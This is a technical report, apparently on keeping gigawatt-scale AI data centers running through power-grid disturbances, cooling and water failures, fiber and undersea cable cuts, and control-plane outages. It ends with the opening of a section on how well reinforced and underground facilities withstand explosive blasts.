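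### The first minute

When the grid voltage collapses, the UPS batteries take over within milliseconds. The control system waits a few seconds in case the voltage recovers, then starts the diesel generators, which need about ten seconds to reach full speed. The generators then synchronize with one another, and transfer switches connect them to the halls block by block. All this takes about a minute. The batteries typically last around five minutes, which leaves time for a second attempt if an engine doesn't start. At one gigawatt, five minutes requires 83 megawatt-hours (MWh) of storage.

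A campus of this size needs 400 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts (MW) each. If each one starts 99% of the time, about four will fail to start in a typical emergency. The operator therefore needs spares for each group of halls, not just one for the whole campus.

Backup systems also differ in how they return the load to the grid. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability standards, describes the main designs. Battery systems, whether central units of 2–5 MW or small ones in the racks, normally return the load as soon as the voltage recovers. Another design uses a heavy flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

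### How one damaged line sent 3,800 MW to backup

Most grid disturbances are much shorter than a blackout. When a line short-circuits, the voltage drops across the area for less than a tenth of a second, until breakers isolate the line. The breakers then reconnect the line, and if the fault hasn't cleared, the voltage dips again.

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. The breakers kept reconnecting the line, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. But many data centers switch to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three in a minute. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* attributes this to 60 data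 centers.

The grid then had more generation than demand, which raises frequency and voltage, but in 2024 both stayed within safe limits. A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts the 2025 loss at about 1,500 MW as well, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying 1,800 MW.

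The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that a wire pulled out of its sleeve on another 230,000-volt line in the area, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the connection overheat. Within half a minute, 2,970 MW of data centers had switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures. Dominion, the local utility, said in a preliminary account that the load returned within 30 minutes.

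The breakers worked correctly, and PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes. But one loose connection had put almost four gigawatts of data centers on their generators at once. If the grid had stayed down, they would all have needed diesel deliveries at the same time.

### New rules for staying connected

Regulators want data centers to ride through such dips, meaning to stay connected or return within seconds. Texas has gone furthest. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which computing sites dropped at least 100 MW, as Utility Dive reports. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out the rule that took effect on August 1, 2026:

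| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Under the Texas rule, a site may draw less power during a deep voltage dip, or switch briefly to its batteries, but it must return to 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering, and sooner if it switched to batteries. If its equipment has to count dips, it must tolerate at least six in 90 seconds. A site that met this rule would have stayed connected during the 2024 Virginia event, when the voltage fell to 25–40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, for at most 0.066 seconds each time.

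The rule would be less effective against a second wave like the one in 2026. Until 2028, a site may disconnect if the voltage stays above 108% for five seconds and its equipment needs protection. Most sites that were operating or had firm agreements by November 14, 2025, are exempt, although ERCOT may sometimes ask them to reduce demand, according to its *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026).

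Industry groups argue that ERCOT has no authority over ordinary electricity customers and object to the cost. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* expects her members to pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or up to $1 billion for a gigawatt campus. The Texas Blockchain Council puts dedicated batteries at more than $1.6 million per megawatt and says nobody has tested them at the necessary scale. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, replies that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to come online. Cooper runs ON.energy, a battery company, and there will be no operating evidence from those sites until they open.

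National rules are further behind. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert with seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies, which carry no penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), also covers sites with their own generation. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

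The proposed standards apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and the data that sites must supply. Minimum ride-through times should follow in 2027.

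PJM acted without waiting for them. Egan and Choi (2026) report that FERC asked PJM in June whether it needed rules on ride-through and on how fast large sites change their demand. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM's November filing includes ride-through provisions meant to prevent a repeat of July 22. In a September draft, PJM (2026) gave sites already being planned, built or operated until November 2027 to comply, or until a year after opening if that is later.

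### When the grid operator wants your generators

Texas can also order a campus to use its backup power. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers new or expanded sites above 75 MW. Operators must disclose backup generators that can carry at least half of a site's demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can have the utility require the site to run those generators or reduce demand, but only after ERCOT has used nearly all its market reserves. Large sites connected after 2025 must also let the utility cut them off during rolling blackouts.

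Running on backup generators when ERCOT orders it makes the grid less likely to collapse, but it uses up fuel that the operator stored for its own emergencies. If a campus with two days of diesel has run for a day on ERCOT's orders, it has only one day left when the grid fails. The operator should reserve some fuel for an outage and plan to meet further orders by cutting demand.

### Six million liters a day

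A gigawatt for 24 hours is 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A diesel generator gets about 3.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity from a liter of fuel, so the campus burns:

24,000,000 kWh ÷ 3.8 kWh per liter = 6.3 million liters a day

A large road tanker carries about 30,000 liters, so 210 tankers would have to arrive every day, one every seven minutes. That is hardly realistic during a war or regional blackout, when hospitals and water companies also need diesel. The Uptime Institute's tiers require only 12 hours of fuel on site. The 238 generators planned for one of Anthropic's Project Rainier data centers would burn about 3.8 million liters a day if each produced 2.5 MW.

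Running on diesel is affordable once the generators are installed. At $1 a liter, the fuel costs $6.3 million a day, about a third of the $17.5 million a day that it costs to leave a campus like Abilene idle. The generators are the main expense, at perhaps $800 million for a gigawatt.

Reducing the load is the easiest way to make the fuel last longer. Enough fuel for two days at full power lasts ten days if the operator stops training and runs only 200 MW of user services and cooling. At 50 MW, which is enough to keep storage, networks and some servers working, it lasts 40 days. Staff should also shut down unneeded generators, because diesel engines run poorly at very low loads.

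Other energy sources have different limits. These estimates assume an efficiency of 38% for diesel engines and simple gas turbines, gas at $4 per million British thermal units from a pipeline and $12 as liquid, and batteries at $250 per kWh:

| Source | One day at 1 GW | Efficiency | CO2 per day | Cost | What ends the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 6.3 million liters | 38% | 17,000 tonnes | $6.3 million a day for fuel | Empty tanks |
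| Pipeline gas | 63 GWh of gas | 38%, or nearly 60% with steam recovery | 13,000 tonnes, or 8,000 with steam recovery | $0.9 million a day for fuel | A pipeline failure |
| Liquefied gas | 10 million liters at −162 °C | 38%, before the energy used to liquefy it | 13,000 tonnes, plus liquefaction | $2.6 million a day for fuel, plus tanks | Empty tanks |
| Batteries | 24 GWh | 85–90% | Depends on the charging source | $6 billion to buy | An empty battery |
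| Nuclear reactor | A small part of one fuel load | About 33% | None at the site | About $16 billion to build | Loss of the grid, at most current plants |

Gas turbines cost more to buy than diesel generators but much less to run, so operators can use them all year. But a campus normally stores almost no gas, and the pipeline holds only a limited reserve. The pipeline also serves other customers, and its compressors may need electricity. In February 2021, power cuts in Texas stopped gas wells and compressors, and the resulting gas shortage shut down more power plants. Turbines that can also burn diesel can run without the pipeline until their tanks are empty.

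A campus can store its reserve on site as liquefied gas. Ten million liters would fill four Olympic swimming pools, and the tanks must be insulated, widely spaced and protected against fire, which makes them expensive and a conspicuous target.

Batteries respond fastest and need no fuel deliveries, but supplying a gigawatt for four hours takes 4 GWh of storage, which costs about $1 billion. They suit short outages and switching between power supplies, and operators can use them to earn money by trading power on ordinary days.

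A reactor runs for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel, but US plants normally shut down when they lose the grid, because they depend on it to take their output and supply their safety systems. Amazon buys power from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, next to one of its campuses, but the campus would not have a private supply in a blackout. Smaller reactors designed to serve a single campus are still mostly planned or under construction. The $16 billion in the table is based on the two newest reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant, which cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW.

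### Running as an island

A site can have enough generation and still be unable to island, which means running on its own generation while disconnected from the public grid. Islanding starts with opening the breaker to the grid, which also stops the site's generators from feeding current into a damaged line. In the July 2026 event, one data center fed current into the fault three times.

At least one generator or battery must then set the frequency for the others to follow. On a large grid, thousands of machines share this job. On an island, a few turbines have to match every change in the campus's demand. If demand drops faster than they can reduce their output, they speed up. The frequency initially changes at a rate of:

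60 hertz × P ÷ (2H) per second

Here P is the imbalance as a share of the generators' capacity, and H is the number of seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply full output. Suppose H is 3 and a training job stops, removing 30% of the load. The frequency then rises by 60 × 0.3 ÷ 6 = 3 hertz per second. After one second it reaches 63 hertz, the highest frequency at which Texas requires computing sites to stay connected. When Virginia lost 3,800 MW, the frequency rose only to 60.092 hertz, because PJM's grid is connected to most of eastern North America.

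Training makes such swings routine because the GPUs work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. At the launch of xAI's Grok 3 model in 2025, Elon Musk said that the generators at the company's Memphis site could not handle these swings, so engineers added Tesla batteries. The batteries must deliver high power but store little energy, since covering 300 MW for ten seconds takes less than 1 MWh. Software can also help by making idle GPUs do useless calculations while the turbines slow down, though this wastes some fuel.

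If the grid fails and the on-site generators can't power the whole campus, the control system must shed load by disconnecting less important halls before the frequency collapses. It should keep pumps, networks and storage running first, then as many user services as the generators can supply. It can disconnect training early, provided the batteries last long enough to save a checkpoint.

If the island collapses, the campus needs a black start, a restart without outside power. A small diesel generator or battery powers the first turbine's starter, oil pumps and controls. That turbine then energizes the campus electrical network and helps start the others. Staff reconnect transformers one at a time because each draws a surge of current when it comes on. They then start the cooling, and finally the computers in blocks. An operator that has never practiced this should expect it to take hours.

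### Memphis, Abilene and a Texas wind farm

Many AI companies built their own generation so they could open before they could connect to the grid, not to survive an attack. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited requests totaling 474 GW (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A plant that supplies a campus until it is connected to the grid may be too small to replace that connection later.

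xAI's Memphis campus began operating in 2024 with rented gas turbines on trailers, before the utility could supply enough power. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW. The site also had 150 MW of grid power and about as much battery capacity. Its turbines could probably carry much of the campus for a long time, but a campus drawing 300 MW would still have to shed over 50 MW as soon as the batteries ran down. Residents and environmental groups objected to the air pollution, especially because the company had run turbines before it had a permit.

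Stargate's Abilene campus has a much larger gap. Its planned gas plant has ten turbines totaling about 360 MW, roughly a third of the gigawatt the campus needs. If the grid failed at full load, the 640 MW shortfall would be 1.8 times the plant's capacity. With an inertia constant (H) of 3 seconds, the frequency would fall by about 18 hertz per second and, within 0.14 seconds, leave the range that Texas requires sites to tolerate. Breakers would have to disconnect two-thirds of the campus almost instantly, or batteries would have to cover the gap. The gas plant can therefore supplement the grid, or run part of the campus as an island if its controls allow it. In island mode, losing one turbine would remove 10% of the supply.

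Texas has also approved an AI data center beside a wind farm. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the data center must quickly reduce its demand in grid emergencies. Wind alone cannot supply a constant load, so a site cut off from the grid would also need batteries or generators for calm hours.

A few operators may avoid the grid altogether. Utility Dive reports that, according to ERCOT, "truly islanded" sites generally fall outside its connection process. Grid failures don't affect such a campus, but it has to buy enough spare generation to cover generator breakdowns, and it can't draw on the grid if its gas supply stops.

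### Replacing a transformer

A damaged power line may take only days to repair, but a large transformer can take years to replace because factories build each one to order and have long waiting lists. The research company Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks in 2025. Delivery adds more time, since a large transformer can weigh more than 200 tonnes and needs special rail cars or trucks.

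A spare main transformer looks like one of the best protective purchases a campus can make. Suppose a campus runs five main transformers at full capacity and has no spare. Losing one removes a fifth of its power. At $3.5 million a day, a 128-week wait for a replacement costs $3.1 billion. A spare that costs $10 million, including storage, pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above about 0.3%.

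The spare must match the voltage and connections of the five transformers it might replace, and it should be stored well away from them. One spare doesn't help much if an attack destroys all five, so an operator with several campuses should use the same design at each and share a larger stock. Utilities also lend one another transformers, although in a widespread attack they would need their spares for homes and hospitals first. Until a replacement arrives, the campus can run whatever load its remaining transformers and generators can carry.

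### When the pumps stop

A site with plenty of electricity can still overheat. If no heat leaves a liquid-cooled rack that draws 120 kilowatts and contains 50 liters of coolant, the coolant warms by about 0.6 °C per second and uses up a 20 °C margin in about 35 seconds. If the flow stops completely, the small amount of liquid touching each chip heats even faster. The chips first slow down, then switch off to protect themselves, so the operator usually loses running time rather than hardware.

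The pumps therefore need battery power, as the computers do. The batteries for this are cheap, because moving water around a gigawatt campus takes only about 10 MW. Chillers are much harder to back up. Song and colleagues estimate that cooling takes 10–20% of a site's power, which would be 100–200 MW at a gigawatt campus. Chillers can also take several minutes to restart after an interruption.

A tank of cold water can cover the gap. In ten minutes, a gigawatt produces 600 billion joules of heat. Water absorbs about 4,200 joules per kilogram for each degree it warms, so if it may warm by 10 °C, the campus needs:

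600,000,000,000 ÷ (4,200 × 10) = 14.3 million kilograms

A tank 30 meters wide and 20 meters high would hold about 14,000 tonnes of water. It might cost around $10 million, very little for a $32 billion campus. But the water absorbs heat only as fast as the pumps can move it. At 24 tonnes a second, the tank would last about ten minutes, and covering four hours would take over 340,000 tonnes. The tank is therefore meant to cool the campus only while the chillers restart.

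The Texas ride-through rule makes this buffer more important. Cooling equipment may disconnect whenever the voltage falls below 35% of normal, but the computers have to return within two seconds after it recovers. A campus that complies with the rule can therefore have its processors at full power while its chillers are still restarting.

Spare chillers deal with ordinary breakdowns. If a hall needs ten chillers and each is available 98% of the time, independently of the rest, then installing eleven leaves the hall short of cooling about 2% of the time, or a week a year. Installing twelve cuts that to 0.15%, or 13 hours a year, and adds another 10% to the cost of the chillers. A hall that is one chiller short has to slow a tenth of its computers, and only a shared failure in the pipes, pumps or controls stops everything.

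Warmer cooling water reduces the need for chillers. Nvidia says its newest racks, Vera Rubin, can use water at 45 °C. In most weather, outdoor radiators and fans can cool water to that temperature without refrigeration, which saves electricity and leaves less equipment to restart. The operator still has to cool the air in the halls for parts the liquid doesn't reach.

### Water and smoke

Evaporative cooling towers save electricity but use a lot of water. Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so removing a gigawatt of heat evaporates about 36,000 tonnes a day. The towers also drain some water to prevent minerals from building up, which brings the total to around 45,000 tonnes. Storing a full day's reserve in case the city supply fails requires a tank three times the size of the ten-minute buffer. A private well doesn't depend on the city supply but needs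 backup power for its pumps.

Closed loops with dry coolers use almost no water after the first filling, but they need power for fans, and for chillers in hot weather. If this takes an extra 5% of the campus's power, or 50 MW, it costs about $22 million a year at $50 per MWh. Each day on backup, generating the extra power burns about 300,000 liters of diesel but saves 45 million liters of water. This is usually worthwhile for a site that may lose its outside supplies. A closed loop can still leak, so the operator needs spare coolant and valves that isolate a broken section.

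Some data centers cool their halls with filtered outside air. This uses little electricity in mild weather, but it can draw in smoke from a wildfire or a burning building. Yandex has had soot enter this way. Particles clog filters and can corrode circuits. Staff can close the vents and recirculate the air if the site has enough chillers to take over. Liquid cooling helps because the liquid carries most of the heat away.

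The generators are harder to protect from smoke because diesel engines and gas turbines need a constant supply of outside air. Blocked filters reduce the generators' output or force them to stop. The operator should keep spare filters for the generators as well as the halls, and place the air intakes where smoke from a single fire is unlikely to reach all of them.

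## How many network routes does an AI site need?

A site that serves users needs at least two routes with no segment in common, and preferably a third so that it still has a spare during repairs. One route is usually enough for sending checkpoints to a backup vault. Joint training with another campus may need one or two, depending on how well each campus can keep training alone.

### What stops when a link fails

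Serving users needs a constant connection but not much bandwidth. A thousand-word answer is about 6,000 bytes, so a user who receives one in ten seconds needs 4.8 kilobits a second. Encryption and packet headers might raise that tenfold. A million simultaneous users would then need about 50 gigabits a second. If the site's only link fails, they all lose the service unless other sites have the spare capacity to serve them.

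When the link to a backup vault fails, training continues while the newest offsite copy gets older. With a 14 TB checkpoint and a 100 Gb/s link, a 14-hour outage raises the recovery point from 37 minutes to about 15 hours. At Abilene's $17.5 million a day, that puts $11 million of work at risk. The operator loses that work only if something also destroys the site before the link is restored. An attacker might well cut the fiber first for that reason, so it is worth having a courier ready to carry a checkpoint out.

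If the link between two campuses fails, a synchronous training run across them stalls until the link returns or the software drops one campus, while a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo only slows down.

### Two carriers, one trench

Two routes are physically diverse if no single event can cut both. Their cables should enter the building on opposite sides and run through separate ducts to the edge of the campus. Beyond the campus, they should follow different roads, cross rivers on different bridges, and use different amplifier huts, the small powered buildings that boost the light signal every 80 to 100 kilometers.

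Buying from two carriers does not guarantee any of this. Digging is expensive, so carriers lease ducts and fibers from one another. Suppose a campus buys one route from carrier A and one from carrier B, but B leases fibers in A's cable for the first ten miles. An excavator can then cut both routes at once. Engineers call links that share a weakness like this a shared risk link group. *ASCEND* (ValizadehAslani, Phatarpekar and colleagues, 2026) includes these groups in an automated method for designing networks, because circuits that look separate on a network diagram may share a conduit.

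In June 2025, someone cut AT&T lines near Waxahachie, Texas, and Charter Communications lines there failed at the same time. Lombardo and Tharp (2025), in *What prosecutors should know about critical infrastructure attacks (CIAs)*, report that the Charter outage alone affected more than 10,000 homes and almost 100 businesses. A customer with a line from each company could have lost both connections.

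The operator Digicel has had similar trouble in Haiti. On October 16, 2025, its traffic fell to almost nothing within 90 minutes after two cuts to its international fiber, according to Cloudflare's *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026). Repairing one cut restored service. A year later, damage along a single road disabled two international lines at once. UA.News' *Damage to Digicel lines causes outage in Haiti* reports that the company suspected gunfire and could not say when its technicians could safely reach the site.

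Before paying for physically separate routes, the site's operator should get surveyed maps of both. The contract should also forbid the carriers from moving either circuit without the operator's permission, since routes that were separate at purchase may end up in the same duct a few years later.

### Expected downtime on land

The most widely used failure rate for fiber cable is 4.39 cuts a year per 1,000 miles. *Fiber Cable Failure Impacts, Survivability Principles, and Measures of Survivability*, a textbook chapter on InformIT, gives this rate and describes a US study of 160 cuts, which took an average of 14 hours to repair. Digging caused almost 60% of the cuts in the study, and in two-thirds of those cases the contractor had notified the cable's owner beforehand.

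These figures date from the 1990s, but later repair times are similar. Zhong, Ghobadi and colleagues (2021) found in *ARROW* that half of the fiber cuts on Facebook's network lasted more than nine hours and 10% lasted more than a day. Careless digging also remains a problem. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* gives 221,717 reports of damage to buried lines in the United States and Canada that year, 51% of them involving telecom and cable television.

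For a 1,000-mile route, the expected downtime is:

4.39 cuts × 14 hours = 61 hours a year, or 0.70% of the time

If a second route of the same length fails independently, both are down for:

0.0070² × 8,760 hours = 0.43 hours, or 26 minutes a year

Suppose the two routes share ten miles of trench, or 1% of the distance. That segment has 0.0439 cuts a year, and each one disables both routes for 14 hours. This adds an average of 37 minutes of downtime a year, more than the rest of the distance causes.

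| Arrangement, 1,000 miles per route | Both or all routes down, per year |
|---|---|
| One route | 61 hours |
| Two independent routes | 26 minutes |
| Two routes that share 10 miles | 1 hour |
| Two routes that share 100 miles | 6.5 hours |
| Three independent routes | 11 seconds |
| Three routes that share the same 10 miles | 37 minutes |

Three routes that share a trench are worse than two that don't. Sharing a trench may add even more downtime in practice, because routes tend to converge in towns and near the site, where people dig more. InformIT cites US figures from 2002 of 13 cuts per 1,000 miles in metropolitan networks and 3 in long-distance ones. At the metropolitan rate, cuts in the shared ten miles alone cause 1.8 hours of downtime a year.

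Slow repairs increase downtime by a larger factor for a pair of routes than for a single route. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that half of Facebook's fiber suppliers repaired their links within 13 hours and 90% within 60, but the slowest averaged 744 hours, or a month. If both routes take 60 hours to repair instead of 14, each is down about four times as long, and the time with both down rises about eighteenfold, to 8 hours a year.

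Bad weather can both cut cables and delay repairs. During a month of floods in Brazil, crews could not safely climb poles to mend overhead cables in electrical storms, according to *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025). The study's underground network had no damage, but it had only 28 kilometers of fiber, which is a small sample.

The 26-minute figure also assumes that nobody cuts both routes on purpose. NCTA, the US cable industry's trade association, counted 18,327 attacks on communications infrastructure in 2025, 59% more than the year before. A document from the FCC, the US communications regulator, gives 9,770 incidents of theft and vandalism for the first half of the year. If the two counts use the same data, the increase had stopped by the second half. Thieves looking for metal have no reason to cut both of a campus's routes on the same night,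 but a saboteur with a map might do so to disconnect the campus.

### Switching to the spare route

The fastest way to use a second route is 1+1 protection. The sender transmits the same signal over both routes, and the receiver switches to the second when the first fails. Such systems traditionally switch within 50 milliseconds. According to InformIT, that limit was based on what early digital equipment could do, and users notice little until an interruption reaches about two seconds. Beyond that, connections start to drop, and after about ten seconds the rush to reconnect can overload the network. A training run with 20-second steps can easily tolerate a two-second pause, provided its software doesn't close the connection first.

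With two routes, protecting against the failure of one doubles the capacity the operator has to buy. Using more routes reduces the share of capacity kept spare, because the remaining routes can divide a failed route's traffic among them. In the five-site synchronous example, each site would need a guaranteed 1,280 Gb/s. The operator could buy two routes of 1,280 Gb/s, for a total of 2,560 Gb/s, or three of 640 Gb/s, for a total of 1,920 Gb/s.

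The cheaper alternative is restoration, in which software looks for free capacity on other fibers after a cut. Zhong and colleagues found that 95% of Facebook's fibers had at least 40% of their spectrum free, yet in simulated cuts only 34% of fibers could have all their traffic restored. Free spectrum can be hard to use because each channel has to keep the same wavelength of light along the whole detour, so that wavelength must be free on every fiber it crosses. Fibers carrying more than 10 terabits a second (Tb/s) were almost never fully restorable, which suggests that restoration would work poorly for the very large links between training campuses.

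Moving channels to another fiber can also take tens of minutes because amplifiers along the new path have to adjust. Zhong and colleagues avoided this delay by filling unused channels with artificial light, which kept the load on the amplifiers steady. On a testbed with 2,000 kilometers of fiber, they restored 2.8 Tb/s in eight seconds.

Fiber can also sense vibrations that give some warning of damage. *Just-in-time Restoration with Distributed Fiber Sensing in Metropolitan Optical Networks* (2026) simulates a network that gets six minutes' notice of each failure and moves its circuits in advance, which prevents 92% of the interruptions. Six minutes is plausible when an excavator is working toward a cable, but the warning would probably be much shorter if someone cut the cable in a manhole.

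### Cables at sea

Maccioni (2026), in *The Hormuz digital chokepoint*, reports 150–200 submarine cable faults a year worldwide. Fishing, anchors and other human accidents cause 70–80% of them. If 1.5 million kilometers of cable are in service, a 10,000-kilometer cable averages about one fault a year. The fault rate per kilometer is at most a twentieth of the rate on land, but repairs have to wait for a ship. Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase* reports that the repair ship was due 13 days after a fault on the West Africa Cable System on October 29, 2026. Congo Telecom switched to backup links and reported no loss of service.

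If a cable has one fault a year and each repair takes two weeks, it is out of service for about two weeks a year, and two independent cables are both out at the same time for about half a day a year. If a war stretches each repair to 90 days, each cable is down a fifth of the time and both are down at the same time for two weeks a year. Repairs took months after the Red Sea cuts of 2024 because ships could not reach the area safely, according to The Federal's *Hormuz block threatens not just oil and gas*.

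Several Red Sea cables failed again on September 5, 2025. A ship's anchor probably damaged four cable systems, according to Capacity Media's *Ship likely cut subsea cables in the Red Sea*. Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) reports that the two main operators in the United Arab Emirates each lost two of the carriers that link them to the wider internet, and that connections between Amazon's regions in Mumbai and Frankfurt were slower for days. But total traffic barely fell, because three other major cables in the Red Sea kept working. Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic without an interruption, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025).

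Such delays are usually too short for a chatbot's users to notice. In an earlier case, Kentik's *Cloud Observer* found that repairs to one cable added about 40 milliseconds on many routes between cloud regions.

The larger danger is losing a whole corridor. The Gulf depends on cables through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, and the five existing cables through Hormuz follow nearly the same path because permits favored Omani waters. The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) cites an assessment that having several operators cannot make up for the shared path. Cables can also be concentrated where they land. Business Standard's *An oceanic task* quotes a retired Indian admiral who says that about 13 of India's 18 cables come ashore on one six-kilometer stretch of beach in Mumbai.

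In the autumn of 2026, an Iranian general called the undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz legitimate targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pakistan undersea cable failure causes internet outage near Strait of Hormuz* describes a cable fault off Pakistan a few weeks later. There was no sign of sabotage, and traffic moved to other routes. A Gulf campus that already uses two cables through the strait would gain more from an overland route than from a third cable through the strait.

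### Private fiber between campuses

Microsoft has built a dedicated network to connect its AI campuses, including the Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company added over 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, partly by laying new fiber and partly by repurposing fiber it had acquired years earlier. Data Center Frontier reports that the network does not carry general cloud traffic, so training jobs don't compete with other customers for capacity.

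The mileage doesn't show how many separate paths there are. The industry usually counts the length of each fiber in a cable separately, so one 700-mile cable with 172 fibers would account for all 120,000 miles, and one excavator could cut it.

Independent routes are valuable if two campuses train synchronously. Fiber between sites 700 miles apart might run for 1,000 miles along roads and railways. With a single route, two campuses the size of Abilene would stand idle for 61 hours a year and waste about $90 million of computing. With two independent routes the waste is about $600,000, and if the routes share ten miles it is $1.5 million, not counting restarts. The single-route figure applies if both campuses wait for every repair. If one campus continues the run alone, the loss is about half as large, and the idle campus could do other work.

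### Satellite and microwave backup

Satellite and microwave links avoid trenches altogether but carry far less data. This table uses round assumed speeds, and the 50 kilobits a second per user estimated above:

| Link | Speed | Time to send 14 TB | Simultaneous text users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-orbit satellite terminal, sending | 40 Mb/s | 32 days | 800 |
| Microwave hop of about 50 km | 1 Gb/s | 31 hours | 20,000 |
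| High-frequency radio hop of a few km | 10 Gb/s | 3.1 hours | 200,000 |
| One fiber channel | 100 Gb/s | 19 minutes | 2 million |

A courier who drives a 14 TB checkpoint for 20 hours moves data at an average of 1.6 Gb/s, 40 times the satellite terminal's speed. The cable that failed off Pakistan has a design capacity of about 38 Tb/s, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل في كابل بحري دولي يهدد جودة الإنترنت بباكستان* (2026). Matching that capacity would take nearly a million such terminals. An analyst quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran war* rejects satellites as an alternative to cables because of this gap in capacity.

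A satellite terminal is still a good purchase, because a few megabits a second are enough for staff to log in, read alarms, shut equipment down safely and redirect users to another site. It needs regular testing. *Characterizing and Improving the Reliability of Broadband Internet Access* (2017) found that older consumer satellite services were available only between 90% and 99% of the time. Newer low-orbit services may well be more reliable.

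Microwave links are most useful close to the campus, where one or two hops can connect the site to a fiber line beyond a shared trench. Covering 1,000 miles would take over 30 towers, each with its own power supply. Heavy rain weakens the signal, especially at the higher frequencies that carry the most data.

### Logins, names and keys

A campus with working GPUs and a working network link can still be unable to operate if remote services it depends on are unavailable. These services, called the control plane, manage logins and disk encryption keys and match names to machines, while the data plane carries the traffic.

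Many cloud systems give each program a temporary credential and renew it through an identity service, which may be in another region. If the credentials last 12 hours and a fiber cut lasts 14, a training job that needs them to write to storage fails 12 hours into the cut, even though every machine it uses is on site.

Domain names have a similar time limit. Machines store the address behind a name for a set period, then look it up again on a name server. If they can't reach one, they can't find services even in the next hall. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another, and its name servers then withdrew their routes from the internet. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because engineers' tools depended on the same names and engineers had to go to the data centers in person.

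Key servers matter most after a power cut. Running machines keep their disk encryption keys in memory, but a restarted machine has to fetch them again. If the link to a distant key server is also down, operators can restore power and cooling and still be unable to read the campus's checkpoints.

The remedy is to run local copies of the identity, name and key services, and to make credentials last longer than a typical repair. Both measures weaken security, since a local key server is another target for thieves and a stolen credential stays useful for longer. The operator can limit the first risk by keeping the keys in tamper-resistant hardware that releases them only to approved machines. Data-residency rules may also restrict where the operator can place copies. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that such rules prevented some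 Amazon customers in the Gulf from moving to cloud regions abroad.

Few operators could list all these dependencies from memory. The surest way to find them is to disconnect the campus from outside networks for a planned day and restart some of the machines during that time.

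## What can reinforced and underground data centers withstand?

A reinforced concrete building can withstand a vehicle bomb at its fence. With a second roof above the first, it can also withstand a mortar round or small rocket. Halls under tens of meters of rock can withstand nearly all conventional weapons. In both cases, an attack could still interrupt service without damaging the servers, because the power, cooling and fiber they need come from outside.

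### How distance weakens a blast

An explosion turns a solid or liquid into hot, dense gas almost instantly. The gas drives a shock wave through the surrounding air, and engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the amount by which it exceeds normal air pressure. They compare explosions of different sizes by their scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

In the formula Z = R/W^(1/3), R is the distance from the explosion and W is the charge's equivalent weight in TNT. Two explosions produce the same overpressure wherever Z is the same. The formula uses a cube root because the energy spreads through a volume of air. Eight times the charge can fill eight times the volume at a given pressure, and a sphere of that volume is twice as wide, so the same overpressure occurs at twice the distance. If the operator moves the fence four times as far from the wall, an attacker at the fence needs 64 times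 as much explosive to put the same pressure on the wall.

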